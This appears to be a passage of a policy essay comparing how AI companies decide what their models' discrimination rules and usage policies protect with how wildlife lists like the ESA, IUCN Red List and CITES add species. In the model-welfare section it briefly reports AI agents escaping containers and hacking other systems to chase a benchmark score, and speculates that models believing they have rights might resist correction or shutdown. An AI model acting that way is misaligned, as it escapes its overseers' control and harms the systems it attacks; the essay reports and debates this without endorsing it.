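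Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publicly did something similar. In January 2025 it rewrote its hateful conduct rules to allow users to call people mentally ill based on their gender or sexual orientation, but it kept both traits on its list of protected characteristics.

Turning a fixed rule into a default is the AI policy equivalent of ending automatic protection. OpenAI has more than one grade of default. A user can override some only with an explicit instruction, while the model may drop others, such as those on tone, because the context suggests it. Suppose a model spec contains the sentence "Don't demean people for their religion." The same wording would have different effects depending on whether it was a hard rule or a default, and on the grade of default. As a hard rule, it would stop the model from writing a bigoted character's speech even for a novelist who asked. As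 a firmer default, it would let the model write the speech at the novelist's request. If it were the weakest kind of default, the model might drop it without any request, because the conversation had already turned to crude jokes.

Businesses that build on a model can also change its defaults. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, lets these businesses adjust Claude's default behavior within the limits of the usage policy, for example by allowing violent scenes on a fiction-writing site. They can also let their own users make such adjustments. A protection may therefore be stronger in one app than in another, and outsiders usually can't see the settings.

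The US agencies at least had to narrow "harm" in public. They proposed the change in April 2025, received about 358,000 comments in 30 days, and published their reasons along with replies to the main objections. They refused to hold hearings, and most of the comments changed nothing, but opponents knew what had happened and could sue over it. An AI company that promises to announce changes to its list should also promise to announce changes to its definitions and to the rank of each rule. Otherwise it could withdraw a protection without breaking its promise.

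### Whether to list at all

A company could also leave traits unlisted and rely on the model's judgment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's old constitution was basically a list of principles. In the January 2026 version, Askell and colleagues generally favor good values and judgment over strict rules. They grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But rule writers can't foresee every situation, and a model that follows rules rigidly may defeat their purpose.

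They also worry that training a model on a rule can teach it more than the rule. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. By the same logic, a model trained on eight protected traits might learn that unfair treatment matters only when the trait is on a list, though this is a guess.

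OpenAI argued for explicit rules two months later. If the only rule is to be helpful and safe, it said, people can't debate where the boundaries lie, and the model ends up deciding everything. Written rules let an outsider tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or intended. Staff can test a model against them, and anyone who wants to change them has to do so explicitly. OpenAI expects written rules to matter more as models improve, because ambiguity will do more harm when models act on their own.

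Some of the disagreement arises because Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote mainly for Claude, while OpenAI describes its spec as meant primarily for humans. In practice, both companies combine explicit rules with broad principles. Anthropic has a few hard constraints for its models and a usage policy full of lists, and OpenAI concedes that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters. Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, finds that many parts of Anthropic's document offer broad principles, but that it often gives concrete tools for interpreting Claude's decisions, such as definitions, examples and a ranking of priorities.

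People who grew up in foster care or a children's home are a good test case because neither Britain's Equality Act nor Anthropic's discrimination clause names them. Many British councils have voted to treat care experience as if the Act did list it. A letting agency might build a screening tool on a chatbot and tell it to mark down applicants who grew up in care.

A model with good judgment might refuse on the first day, before any campaigner had written to a company. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to care about people it isn't working for, which includes the applicants. But they also ask it to follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, with less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. The agency can easily argue that tenants with no family to fall back on are more likely to miss the rent. Claude might refuse this agency and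 help the next one, and a rejected applicant would have no written rule to cite.

A model that applied a closed list would help both agencies until someone changed the list. Under a rule about "protected groups", as in OpenAI's February 2025 spec, the model would still have to judge whether care leavers are such a group, so the first applicant would be no better off than under Anthropic's approach. The advantage of a written rule comes later, when a charity can point to the gap, the company can add care experience or an example about it, and anyone can check whether the next model behaves differently.

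Anthropic's usage policy also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on traits. A qualified person must review any AI recommendation to approve, deny or rank a rental application before the agency acts on it, and the agency must tell the applicant that it used AI. This protects care leavers without naming them, though review does little if the reviewer shares the agency's prejudice. The requirement doesn't apply when the model only carries out a fixed rule and exercises no judgment about the individual, so an agency that orders the model to reject every care leaver might avoid the review. Whether the discrimination clause covered care leavers would then matter a great deal.

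Canadian judges decide from general principles whether an unnamed trait deserves protection. Under *Corbiere*, a ground that the court has recognized counts in every later case, so its decisions build up a list. OpenAI compares its own spec to a written constitution that needs case law to settle hard cases. But a court publishes its decisions, while a chatbot refuses a letting agency's request in a private conversation, and the refusal binds nobody. For such refusals to lead to a new entry, someone at the company would have to collect them, notice that they concerned the same trait, and decide whether the model had been right.

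## How much evidence is needed to add an entry

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a standard for how many such refusals, or what other evidence, would justify a new entry. Conservationists have written an evidence standard for each of their three lists. All three have been applied to the polar bear, and they can lead to different decisions about the same animal because they have different rules for handling doubt and cost.

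### The Endangered Species Act

To list a species under the ESA, an agency must find that it is endangered or threatened because of at least one of five factors:

- present or threatened destruction of its habitat or range
- overuse for commercial, recreational, scientific or educational purposes
- disease or predation
- inadequate existing regulation
- other natural or human-made factors that affect its survival

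Any one of them is enough, as the National Agricultural Law Center points out. The agency must also consider what states and foreign governments are already doing to protect the species.

Congress requires the agencies to base listing decisions "solely" on the best scientific and commercial data available. "Commercial data" means facts about trade, such as how many pelts dealers sold, not the cost of protection. Congress added the word "solely" in 1982, after the Reagan administration had begun using economic analysis in listing decisions. Because the data only has to be the best "available," the agencies don't have to wait for better research, and thin data can be enough if nobody has anything better.

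The agencies later made the exclusion of costs explicit in a regulation, which says they must decide "without reference to possible economic or other impacts of such determination". They deleted that phrase in 2019, restored it in 2024 and proposed deleting it again in November 2025. They say in the Federal Register (2025) that they prefer the shorter text because it follows the statute more closely. The marked-up text in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2025) keeps the rest of the sentence, so the agencies would still have to decide solely on information about the species' status.

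In practice, the deletion would change what the agencies publish. Doyle (2025), in *Trump admin revives idea of allowing FYI cost studies in ESA listings*, explains that officials may compile cost figures for the public but may not use them to decide on a listing. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) predicts no change in the number of listings. That may be right, and taxpayers have a fair interest in knowing what a listing costs. But a biologist who has just read that protecting a fish will cost farmers $200 million might want firmer proof that the fish is in trouble, and this would be hard to detect from the decision. NOAA Fisheries' *2025 Proposed Rules to Revise Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2025) still described the listing rule as a proposal in May 2026, and the two final rules the Fish and Wildlife Service issued that July didn't include the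 deletion.

The same proposal would change the rule for how far ahead the agencies look when they decide whether a species is threatened. Under the 2024 wording, the "foreseeable future" extends as far as they can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about the threats and the species' responses. Under the 2019 wording, which the proposal would restore, it extends only as far as they can reasonably determine that both are "likely". The agencies say both versions rest on the same 2009 legal memo and their interpretation hasn't changed. Neither version gives a number of years or a probability.

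In 2008 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened, mainly because warming was melting the sea ice from which it hunts seals. The agency looked 45 years ahead, which it took to be three bear generations. It also issued a special rule that kept people from using the listing against greenhouse gas emissions from outside the bear's range. Officials could not weigh the cost of cutting emissions when deciding whether to list the bear, but they had much more freedom in deciding what the listing would do.

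### The IUCN Red List

The IUCN's assessors use numbers where the ESA uses words like "likely". Each of their five criteria, A to E, has thresholds for three grades of threat. A species needs to meet only one criterion, and it gets the most serious grade that any of them supports. The table gives simplified thresholds and the polar bear's figures from its 2015 assessment.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered | Polar bear |
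|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Decline over 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% or more | 50% or more | 80% or more | 71% chance of losing more than 30% |
| B. Small range, plus signs such as fragmentation and continuing decline | Under 20,000 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 100 km² | Millions of km² |
| C. Few mature animals, plus continuing decline | Under 10,000 | Under 2,500 | Under 250 | About 26,000 bears of all ages |
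| D. Very few mature animals | Under 1,000 | Under 250 | Under 50 | As above |
| E. Calculated chance of extinction in the wild | 10% within 100 years | 20% within 20 years or five generations | 50% within 10 years or three generations | Not the basis of the grade |

Criterion A has higher thresholds (50%, 70% and 90%) for past declines whose causes have clearly stopped, are understood and can be reversed. Criterion B has a second set of thresholds for the area a species occupies within its range.

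The polar bear falls far short of criterion B and also fails D. It probably fails C too, although C counts only adults. Its grade therefore depends on a forecast under criterion A. Eric Regehr and colleagues, whose work the assessors used, put a polar bear generation at 11.5 years and so looked 35 to 41 years ahead. They used satellite records to measure how fast the sea ice was retreating in each part of the bear's range, then ran simulations in which bear numbers changed with the ice. They found a 71% chance that the population would fall by more than 30%, a 7% chance of a fall of more than half, and less than a 1% chance of a fall of more than 80%. The IUCN therefore graded the bear as vulnerable.

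The 71% estimate is uncertain. Regehr and colleagues linked bear numbers to sea ice in three ways, and the chance of a 30% fall ranged from 20% to 95% across them. The criteria specify how large a decline must be, but not how sure an assessor has to be that it will happen. The IUCN tells assessors to take a "precautionary but realistic" attitude to this uncertainty, which leaves a good deal to their judgment.

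When assessors know too little about a species to apply any criterion, they classify it as "data deficient" instead of grading its risk. The IUCN warns people not to treat these species as safe. The category holds more than 20,000 species. The killer whale is among them, partly because biologists still disagree about whether it is one species or several. The US agencies avoided this problem by listing a single population. Jan Borgelt and colleagues (2022) trained a model on species with known grades and used it to predict the risk to 7,699 data-deficient ones. They predicted that 56% were threatened, twice the share among species that assessors had graded.

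AI companies could use a category like this for traits that nobody has studied. If nobody has complained that Claude helps people discriminate by clan, this may be because such discrimination rarely happens, or because the victims have never heard of Claude's usage policy. When a company publishes only its final list, readers can't tell whether staff considered a missing trait and rejected it or nobody has studied it.

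### CITES

To enter Appendix I of CITES, a species must be threatened with extinction, and trade must affect it or be capable of affecting it. In 1994 the parties set biological criteria for the first requirement in Resolution Conf. 9.24, which they have amended many times. A species meets them if it has a small wild population, a restricted range or a marked decline. A small population or restricted range counts only in combination with a further weakness, such as shrinking habitat or large swings in numbers. The resolution gives figures, such as fewer than 5,000 animals for a small population or a fall of at least half within ten years or three generations for a marked decline, but the parties treat these as guidelines.

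To add a species to Appendix II, the parties must know, or be able to infer or project, that its trade needs regulating, either to keep it from qualifying for Appendix I in the near future or to stop harvesting from reducing the wild population to a dangerous level. Being able to infer this matters because smugglers don't report their sales. A delegate can instead argue from rising prices or airport seizures.

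In 2013 the United States proposed moving the polar bear from Appendix II to Appendix I. The parties rejected the proposal by 42 votes to 38, with 46 abstentions. A projected loss of 30% would have fallen well short of the 50% guideline. Trade wasn't the main threat either, and a ban on exporting pelts wouldn't have stopped the sea ice from melting. The Congressional Research Service notes that under CITES a species is judged on the threat from trade, while an ESA listing may rest on several kinds of threat.

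Conf. 9.24 also has a precautionary clause. If the parties are uncertain about a species' status or the effect of trade, they are to "act in the best interest of the conservation of the species concerned" and adopt measures proportionate to the anticipated risks. Delegates could cite this clause for or against listing the polar bear in Appendix I, depending on whether they emphasized conservation or proportionality. But the clause does rule out the argument, often successful elsewhere, that nobody should act until the data are certain.

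The ESA has no such clause. In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), a federal appeals court held that the agency couldn't resolve uncertainty by assuming the worst case for endangered right whales. The case was about fishing gear, but opponents of a listing can use the same reasoning.

### A threshold for acting under uncertainty

A little algebra can make precaution more exact. Suppose someone has to decide whether to add an entry, and p is the probability that protection is warranted. Let H be the harm from wrongly leaving the entry out, and C the harm from wrongly adding it.

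Leaving it out is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost is pH. Adding it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Adding is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)C

Multiplying out the right side gives pH > C − pC. Moving pC to the left gives p(C + H) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly omitting an entry does nine times as much harm (H) as adding a needless one (C), the threshold is C/(C + 9C), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, and if H is 99 times C, it is 1%. A list-keeper who adds entries at just over 10% will be wrong about almost nine in ten of them. The formula justifies this error rate because omissions are so much more harmful, but critics will have plenty of needless entries to point to.

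For instance, someone could ask whether the polar bear should be graded as endangered instead of vulnerable. Regehr and colleagues' central estimate was a 7% chance that the population would fall by more than half. That is below a 10% threshold, but their estimates ranged from zero to 35%, so a different assumption about ice would have changed the answer.

The main difficulty is that people disagree about H and C. No common unit exists for comparing a logger's lost income with an owl species' possible extinction. If an environmental group puts H at fifty times C, its threshold is about 2%. If a timber company puts H at twice C, its threshold is 33%. Even if they agreed that p is 15%, the group would want the species listed and the company would not. The ESA doesn't follow the formula. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the US Supreme Court concluded that Congress had viewed the value of endangered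 species as "incalculable". Taken literally, that would lower the threshold to zero and put every species on the list. Congress instead required the agencies to consider only risk.

How much evidence an entry needs also depends on what it requires or forbids, so nobody can set the amount before knowing what the entry will do. A duty to consider an animal's welfare is much less restrictive than a ban on catching it and therefore takes less evidence to justify.

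The estimate of p may itself be uncertain. If a decision is final and must be made today, only the average matters, so a well-measured 10% justifies the same choice as a guess ranging from zero to 35% that averages 10%. In practice, people can often do more research or undo the decision later. A vague estimate is then a reason to investigate, or to add a temporary entry in the meantime, because an unneeded entry can be deleted but extinction is permanent.

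For a trait such as caste, p also includes a moral judgment. More surveys won't bring two people's estimates of p closer unless they first agree on what would justify protection.

### How octopuses and crabs entered UK law

British lawmakers dealt with that problem by settling the moral question first. Animal welfare law rests on the idea that suffering matters, so in 2021, when Parliament was considering a bill on animal sentience, the open question was which invertebrates can suffer. The government commissioned a review from a team at the London School of Economics led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The team defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings such as pain, pleasure, hunger and warmth, and went through more than 300 studies of cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). They looked for eight things:

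1. The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that respond to damage.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It trades off a threat against a reward, for example by putting up with more electric shock to keep a better shell.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
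7. It learns by association, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. It values painkillers or anesthetics when it is injured.

The neurobiologist Robyn Crook had published an experiment that year that tested the last item. Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid in a chamber they had liked, and they avoided that chamber afterward. When Crook then numbed the injury in a different chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses injected with harmless salt water instead of acid did not come to prefer the chamber where they got the anesthetic.

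Birch and colleagues called the evidence of sentience "very strong" if they were highly confident that an animal met at least seven criteria, "strong" at five and "substantial" at three. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. The evidence was much weaker for many shrimps and for the nautilus, but the team thought this was largely because few people had studied them. They recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, giving the less-studied animals the benefit of the doubt because the evidence for their relatives was stronger. The IUCN would probably have called some of these less-studied animals data deficient.

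Philosophers can dispute the choice of criteria. Someone who believes that feeling requires a mammal's cortex won't be persuaded by any score out of eight. The criteria also count equally, although a nerve cell that detects damage is much weaker evidence of feeling than an animal seeking out relief. But because the team had published its criteria, critics could say which one they rejected and how the result would change.

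The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act became law in April 2022 and covers all non-human vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation. The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to animals' welfare when making policy, and ministers have to reply. It doesn't ban boiling lobsters, so little was at stake for restaurants and fishing fleets. C was therefore small, and even the weaker evidence about shrimps could pass. Costs can grow after listing, though. In December 2025 the government said in its animal welfare strategy that boiling live decapods wasn't an acceptable way to kill them.

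### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

Anthropic faced a much harder version of the same question in 2026. Since November 12, its usage policy has forbidden users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". This wording is narrow, since swearing at Claude once isn't sustained, and a safety researcher who spends a week trying to distress it has a purpose. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which limits the rule to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The announcement exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and model testing and research.

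The words "our models" narrow the clause further, so a user who uses Claude to torment another company's chatbot doesn't break it. The UK Act, by contrast, covers an octopus no matter who keeps it. A company can sensibly make rules only about its own products, but if the entry exists because a model might suffer, another company's chatbot may have just as good a claim to protection.

The announcement leaves open what the rule protects, as Goa complains in the headline. Askell and colleagues do give a reason in Claude's constitution. They aren't sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests count for their own sake, but they think the issue is "live enough to warrant caution". This is a precautionary argument like the one in Conf. 9.24, and it gives no figure for how likely the harm has to be.

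According to Goa, Kyle Fish, who researches model welfare at Anthropic, estimated a 15% chance of consciousness in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself 15% to 20%. At 15%, the formula favors a ban if wrongly omitting it would be about six times as bad as wrongly adding it. But 15% is too high a value for p, because a model could be conscious without being hurt by insults. It is also a guess, and no test for models compares with Crook's chambers. The first four of Birch's criteria are about nerves, brains and drugs, so they don't apply to software. A model could appear to meet the behavioral ones because it was trained on millions of descriptions of people in pain.

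Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the whole approach. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, he argues that the company's reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, so Claude's own expressions of uncertainty prove nothing. That is a good argument against counting Claude's 15% to 20% as evidence, but it doesn't bring p to zero. Although Suleyman states flatly that AIs are not conscious, when he discusses the science he says that consciousness is "very likely biological" and accepts that the question isn't settled.

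His other argument is about C. He thinks a model that has learned that it may have rights will act as if it has them, and people may be unable to control it. He points to an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents broke out of their containers and hacked other systems, and asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports an interview after the ban in which he called efforts to protect model welfare "very dangerous" and said Microsoft wouldn't adopt them while he was there. If he is right, C includes a share of the risk of losing control of AI, and a 15% chance that models can suffer wouldn't come close to justifying the entry.

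But he mainly objects to what Anthropic teaches Claude, and the ban is a rule for users. A company could forbid people to torment a model without ever telling the model that it might suffer. In Anthropic's case the two aren't fully separate, because the company enforces the ban partly through Claude's ability to end a conversation, which it introduced in August 2025 as part of its model welfare work. The hacking incident doesn't support his claim very well, since those agents were pursuing a benchmark score and he doesn't suggest they believed they had rights. Researchers could test the claim directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on welfare and one without, and comparing how each responds to correction and shutdown.

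Apart from that risk, the ban probably harms users very little. Few people have a good reason to be cruel to a chatbot for hours, and the worst likely mistake is that Anthropic cuts off a horror writer. Anthropic said in 2025 that the vast majority of users would never see Claude end a conversation, but as of October 2026 it had not published figures on how often this happens. People could learn more about C from those figures, and from the share of cases that turned out to be fiction or research, than they could learn about p from another estimate of consciousness.

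### What would justify a new protected attribute

OpenAI has published explicit criteria for a different list. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles the gravest risks from its models, and it names "tracked categories" that OpenAI tests for before releasing a model. In the version of April 2025, a risk had to meet five criteria to become one:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
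- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people couldn't already cause that harm, on that scale or at that cost, with tools from before frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage comes at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI kept others, including nuclear and radiological risks, as "research categories" until it could judge them better. These research categories are in effect a public data-deficient list. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which the first version of the framework covered, and left it to other policies.

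Almost no protected attribute would meet these criteria, because discrimination, such as landlords turning people away, existed long before chatbots. Requiring measurability makes sense for a company that has to run a test before each release, but it would be a mistake for a list of traits because it would leave out people whom nobody has studied, who may need an entry most. Publishing the criteria is still worth copying. If Anthropic published five criteria for its discrimination clause, even debatable ones, someone who wanted age or care experience added would know what evidence to send.

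One kind of evidence is unequal treatment by the models themselves. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several language models matched texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked the models to make decisions about the speakers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they sentenced those speakers to death 27.7% of the time, against 22.8% for speakers of standard American English. Experiments like this cost little to run, and a company can repeat them on every new model.

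Tests that find a model treating groups unequally don't always support a new entry. Race was already a standard protected attribute when models were found to discriminate by race through dialect, so a company might do better to change the training or define "race" more fully than to add dialect to the list. Some unequal treatment is also fine, since a model ought to answer a ten-year-old differently from a forty-year-old. These tests also measure how a model behaves, so they are better evidence for changing a model spec than for changing a usage policy.

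For a usage policy, the more relevant evidence shows harm that people do to each other, such as court judgments, surveys of tenants, or cases in the company's own records where users asked for help in excluding someone. Outsiders have almost no access to those records. Small groups will produce fewer cases, so if the company only counted cases, it would address the most common forms of discrimination first and might never reach the rest. It would be fairer to ask how often people with the trait suffer this treatment, and how badly.

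Legal recognition is the easiest evidence to check. When a legislature adds a trait to its discrimination law, people have usually spent years documenting the harm and arguing about exceptions, and a company can use that work. But a company that required legal recognition would always have to wait for legislation, the slowest part of the process, and would have to decide which countries' laws count. Many countries have no law against discrimination based on sexual orientation, and some punish gay people. Recognition in several legal systems should therefore be treated as strong evidence for an entry, and lack of recognition as only weak evidence against it.

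Age would qualify under almost any combination of these. Courts have decided thousands of cases about age discrimination at work, and wrongly adding age to the clause would do little harm. Care experience has much less law and fewer studies behind it, but wrongly adding it would also do little harm. Under the threshold formula, a company should therefore require less proof for care experience than for an entry that would block a great many harmless requests, such as postcodes.

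## Who may propose a change, and what reply they are owed

A charity for care leavers could collect surveys, court cases and test results and still change nothing if nobody at an AI company has to read them. Anyone who files a proper petition under the ESA has a right to a published answer, while only governments can put a proposal to a vote under CITES. OpenAI and Anthropic both take comments from the public, but neither has promised to reply to someone who proposes a change.

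### An ESA petition, step by step

Filing a petition costs nothing, and the petitioner doesn't have to be a scientist. The petition must name the species, describe its range and numbers, explain the threats to it and include copies of the sources. At least 30 days before filing, petitioners must also notify the wildlife agency of each state where the species lives. If a required part is missing, the federal agency can turn the petition away without judging its merits, but must tell the petitioner why.

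Staff first screen the petition for substantial information that listing *may* be warranted. Under the regulations, that means enough to persuade a reasonable person of this after an impartial review of the science. Staff rely on the petition and on what they can readily find, and don't begin new research. If they say no, the petitioner can sue, or file again with better evidence. If they say yes, the agency reviews the species' status in full and decides whether to list it.

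| Stage | Time limit | What the agency must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 90 days from receiving the petition, where practicable | Its finding on whether the petition contains substantial information |
| Decision on the merits | 12 months from receiving the petition | Its finding that listing is warranted, not warranted, or warranted but precluded by more urgent work |
| Proposed rule | Promptly after a "warranted" finding | The full text, with an invitation to comment, and a summary in local newspapers |
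| Final rule | One year from the proposal, plus up to six months if there is substantial disagreement about the data | The rule with a summary of the data behind it, or a notice that withdraws the proposal and explains why |

The first two time limits run from the day the petition arrives, so a slow screening should leave less time for the full review instead of delaying the decision. But the agencies often miss both limits, and petitioners sue.

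"Warranted but precluded" means that the species qualifies for the list but the agency is busy with species that need listing more. The agency has to give its reasons and show that it is making progress on those other species. The law then treats the petition as new, so another decision is due within 12 months. The monarch butterfly got this answer in 2020. Meanwhile the species gets very little protection. *Getting Species on Board the Ark One Lawsuit at a Time* (Tutchton, 2014) points out that neither a petition nor a proposed rule brings any of the Act's substantive protections.

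Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, and anyone who asks within 45 days can get a public hearing. The agency answers the main comments together in the final rule. If a state's wildlife agency objects and the federal agency goes ahead anyway, the federal agency must give the state a separate written justification. Ordinary petitioners have no right to one. But a published finding is more useful to everyone else than a letter to the petitioner, because opponents can check it and the next petitioner can see what evidence fell short.

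### Proposals under CITES and to the IUCN

A government that wants to add a species to Appendix I or II must send its proposal to the treaty's secretariat at least 150 days before the conference. The proposal includes a supporting statement on the species' biology, its numbers and the trade in it, which the other governments can read before they vote. Campaigners and traders may attend and speak as observers, but only governments can propose a listing, so a zoologist who thinks a gecko needs protection has to persuade a government to propose one.

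Some governments make this easier than others. Before each conference, the US Fish and Wildlife Service asks the public for suggestions. It then publishes which proposals it is likely to submit, unlikely to submit or undecided about, with its reasons. An American zoologist who suggests a change may therefore get at least an indirect answer, though the treaty doesn't require one.

Anyone can challenge a Red List grade, but only on the basis of the IUCN's published criteria. A timber company can argue that assessors overestimated a tree's decline, but not that the grade is bad for business. The IUCN first asks the two sides to settle the matter. If they can't, a standards committee decides from written arguments.

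### Whether outsiders choose worse species

Critics of the ESA's petition system say that campaigners use it to block development, and so distract the Fish and Wildlife Service from the species in most danger. The biologist Berry Brosi and the law professor Eric Biber tested this in a 2012 study in *Science*. They took 913 US land and freshwater species listed from 1986 onward, and compared those the agency had chosen itself with those whose listing had involved a petition, a lawsuit or both. For the comparison, they used scores that the agency gives listed species when it plans their recovery. The scores reflect how threatened a species is, whether protecting it conflicts with development, and whether the entry covers a full species or only a subspecies or population.

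The species that outsiders put forward were more threatened, on average, than those the agency chose itself. If the two groups didn't differ, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times (P = 0.0005). The difference was clearest for species that people had gone to court over. Petitioned species on their own did not differ significantly from the rest (P = 0.093).

The critics were partly right about motives. The outsiders' species conflicted with development more often, and more of them were subspecies or populations. But species that conflicted with development also tended to be more threatened, whoever had proposed them, as one would expect, since development is one of the main threats. Among the species that conflicted with development, too, the outsiders' choices were more threatened than the agency's (P = 0.046). A group may well propose a fish because somebody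 wants to dam its river, and still be right that the fish is threatened.

Outsiders may do well because no agency can employ experts on all of the more than 100,000 plant and animal species in the United States. *Officious Intermeddlers or Citizen Experts?*, an earlier study by Biber and Brosi with similar results, suggests that public participation helps by collecting scattered information. For example, the Xerces Society, a group that specializes in insects, petitioned in 2013 to list the rusty patched bumble bee, with evidence that it had vanished from most of its former range. The agency listed it in 2017.

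The study has important limits. Only listed species have recovery scores, so Brosi and Biber couldn't examine the petitions that failed. They found that petitioned species eventually got listed at a higher rate than species on the agency's own waiting list, but differences in how the data were collected ruled out a statistical test. The scores also come from the agency, though they broadly agreed with a nonprofit's. Some of the species that people sued over may have declined while they waited. Above all, the comparison doesn't measure staff time, and a petition for a deserving species can still delay work on one that needs help more.

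Even so, people on both sides accepted part of the result. Gary Frazer, who ran the Fish and Wildlife Service's endangered species program, called citizen involvement "valuable and useful" (Thompson 2012, *Citizen provision found beneficial to US Endangered Species Act*). A writer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which often represents landowners against the government, disagreed with Brosi and Biber on some points but said anecdotal experience supported their conclusions. Yet in 2011 the agency had asked Congress to cap its spending on answering petitions.

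### Petitions for hundreds of species

The agency's main problem was the number of species it was asked to list. In 2007 the conservation group WildEarth Guardians filed two "mega-petitions", one for 206 species and one for 475. In 2010 the Center for Biological Diversity petitioned for another 404 species in the rivers and wetlands of the Southeast. The agency counted petitions for more than 1,230 species over four years, nearly as many as it had listed in the previous three decades.

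Tutchton, then WildEarth Guardians' chief lawyer, defends the strategy. He argues that the agency, citing its budget, had left thousands of species unlisted that probably qualified, and that single petitions weren't changing this. He writes that the mega-petitions and a "BioBlitz" of lawsuits over about six weeks finally got the agency's attention and led to a settlement in 2011. In the settlement, WildEarth Guardians agreed to petition for no more than ten species a year for several years.

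The quality of these petitions varied widely. Only 29 of the 206 species in the first one passed the agency's screening. The petitioners had relied heavily on a database that ranks species by how imperiled they are, and had said little about what threatened most of them. Of the 404 species in the Southeast petition, 374 passed. We can't tell from Brosi and Biber's results whether outsiders choose well when they propose many species at once, because few if any of these species can have been listed in time for the study.

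In 2016 the two agencies limited each petition to one species, including its subspecies and populations. They explained that when a petition covered many species, staff often struggled to work out which evidence applied to which species. The limit slows bulk filing, but a group with good cases for 200 species can still file 200 petitions on the same day, as long as it argues each case separately and notifies the states each time.

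A similar limit would protect an AI company's staff much less, because anyone can now ask a chatbot to write 200 petitions, each for a different trait and with its own sources. The company could have a model screen petitions first, but people would then need to check a sample of the rejections, especially for traits the model has little information about.

### How OpenAI changes its Model Spec

An engineer at OpenAI who thinks the model spec should mention care leavers can propose the wording. In March 2026 OpenAI said that dozens of employees had contributed text and that many more had given input from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other teams. A broad group from these teams approves the final version. OpenAI says its staff can often reach real consensus, especially once they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to see where they disagree.

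Outsiders can use feedback forms or publish criticism that someone at OpenAI might read. OpenAI made the spec open source partly so that people can criticize specific passages, and it has credited public feedback with many changes. But in its description of the process, OpenAI doesn't promise to answer proposals, reply by a deadline or explain refusals.

This resembles CITES, where an outsider needs a member to sponsor a proposal. But under CITES anyone can find out which government made a proposal, what evidence it gave and how the vote went, while OpenAI keeps its internal proposals and refusals private. A charity that sent in a form and saw no change a year later couldn't tell whether the approving group had rejected its idea or nobody had opened the message.

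OpenAI explains itself to some extent. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to giving users of products such as ChatGPT "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". That commitment covers important rules the company has adopted, not proposals it has rejected. OpenAI also publishes release notes, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) collects. The notes for August 18, 2026 describe new guidance on teenagers and on false premises, then mention "a few other small changes and copy edits", which could easily include adding a trait to an example or deleting one.

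The October 2026 revision didn't obviously give outsiders a larger role. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said that it writes the spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them. A business can customize its own chatbot immediately, but it has no vote on the defaults for everyone else.

### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

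OpenAI has gone further with "collective alignment", its term for research on gathering public views about how models should behave. After pilot studies, the company published *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes an exercise that began with a survey and led to changes in the spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on contentious subjects, with four possible replies to each. They ranked the replies, explained their choices, scored some ready-made criteria for a good reply and could write their own. They all had to be able to read English, but could write their explanations in their own languages. They didn't read the spec itself.

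OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The 80% may overstate how well the spec matches people's views, because the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

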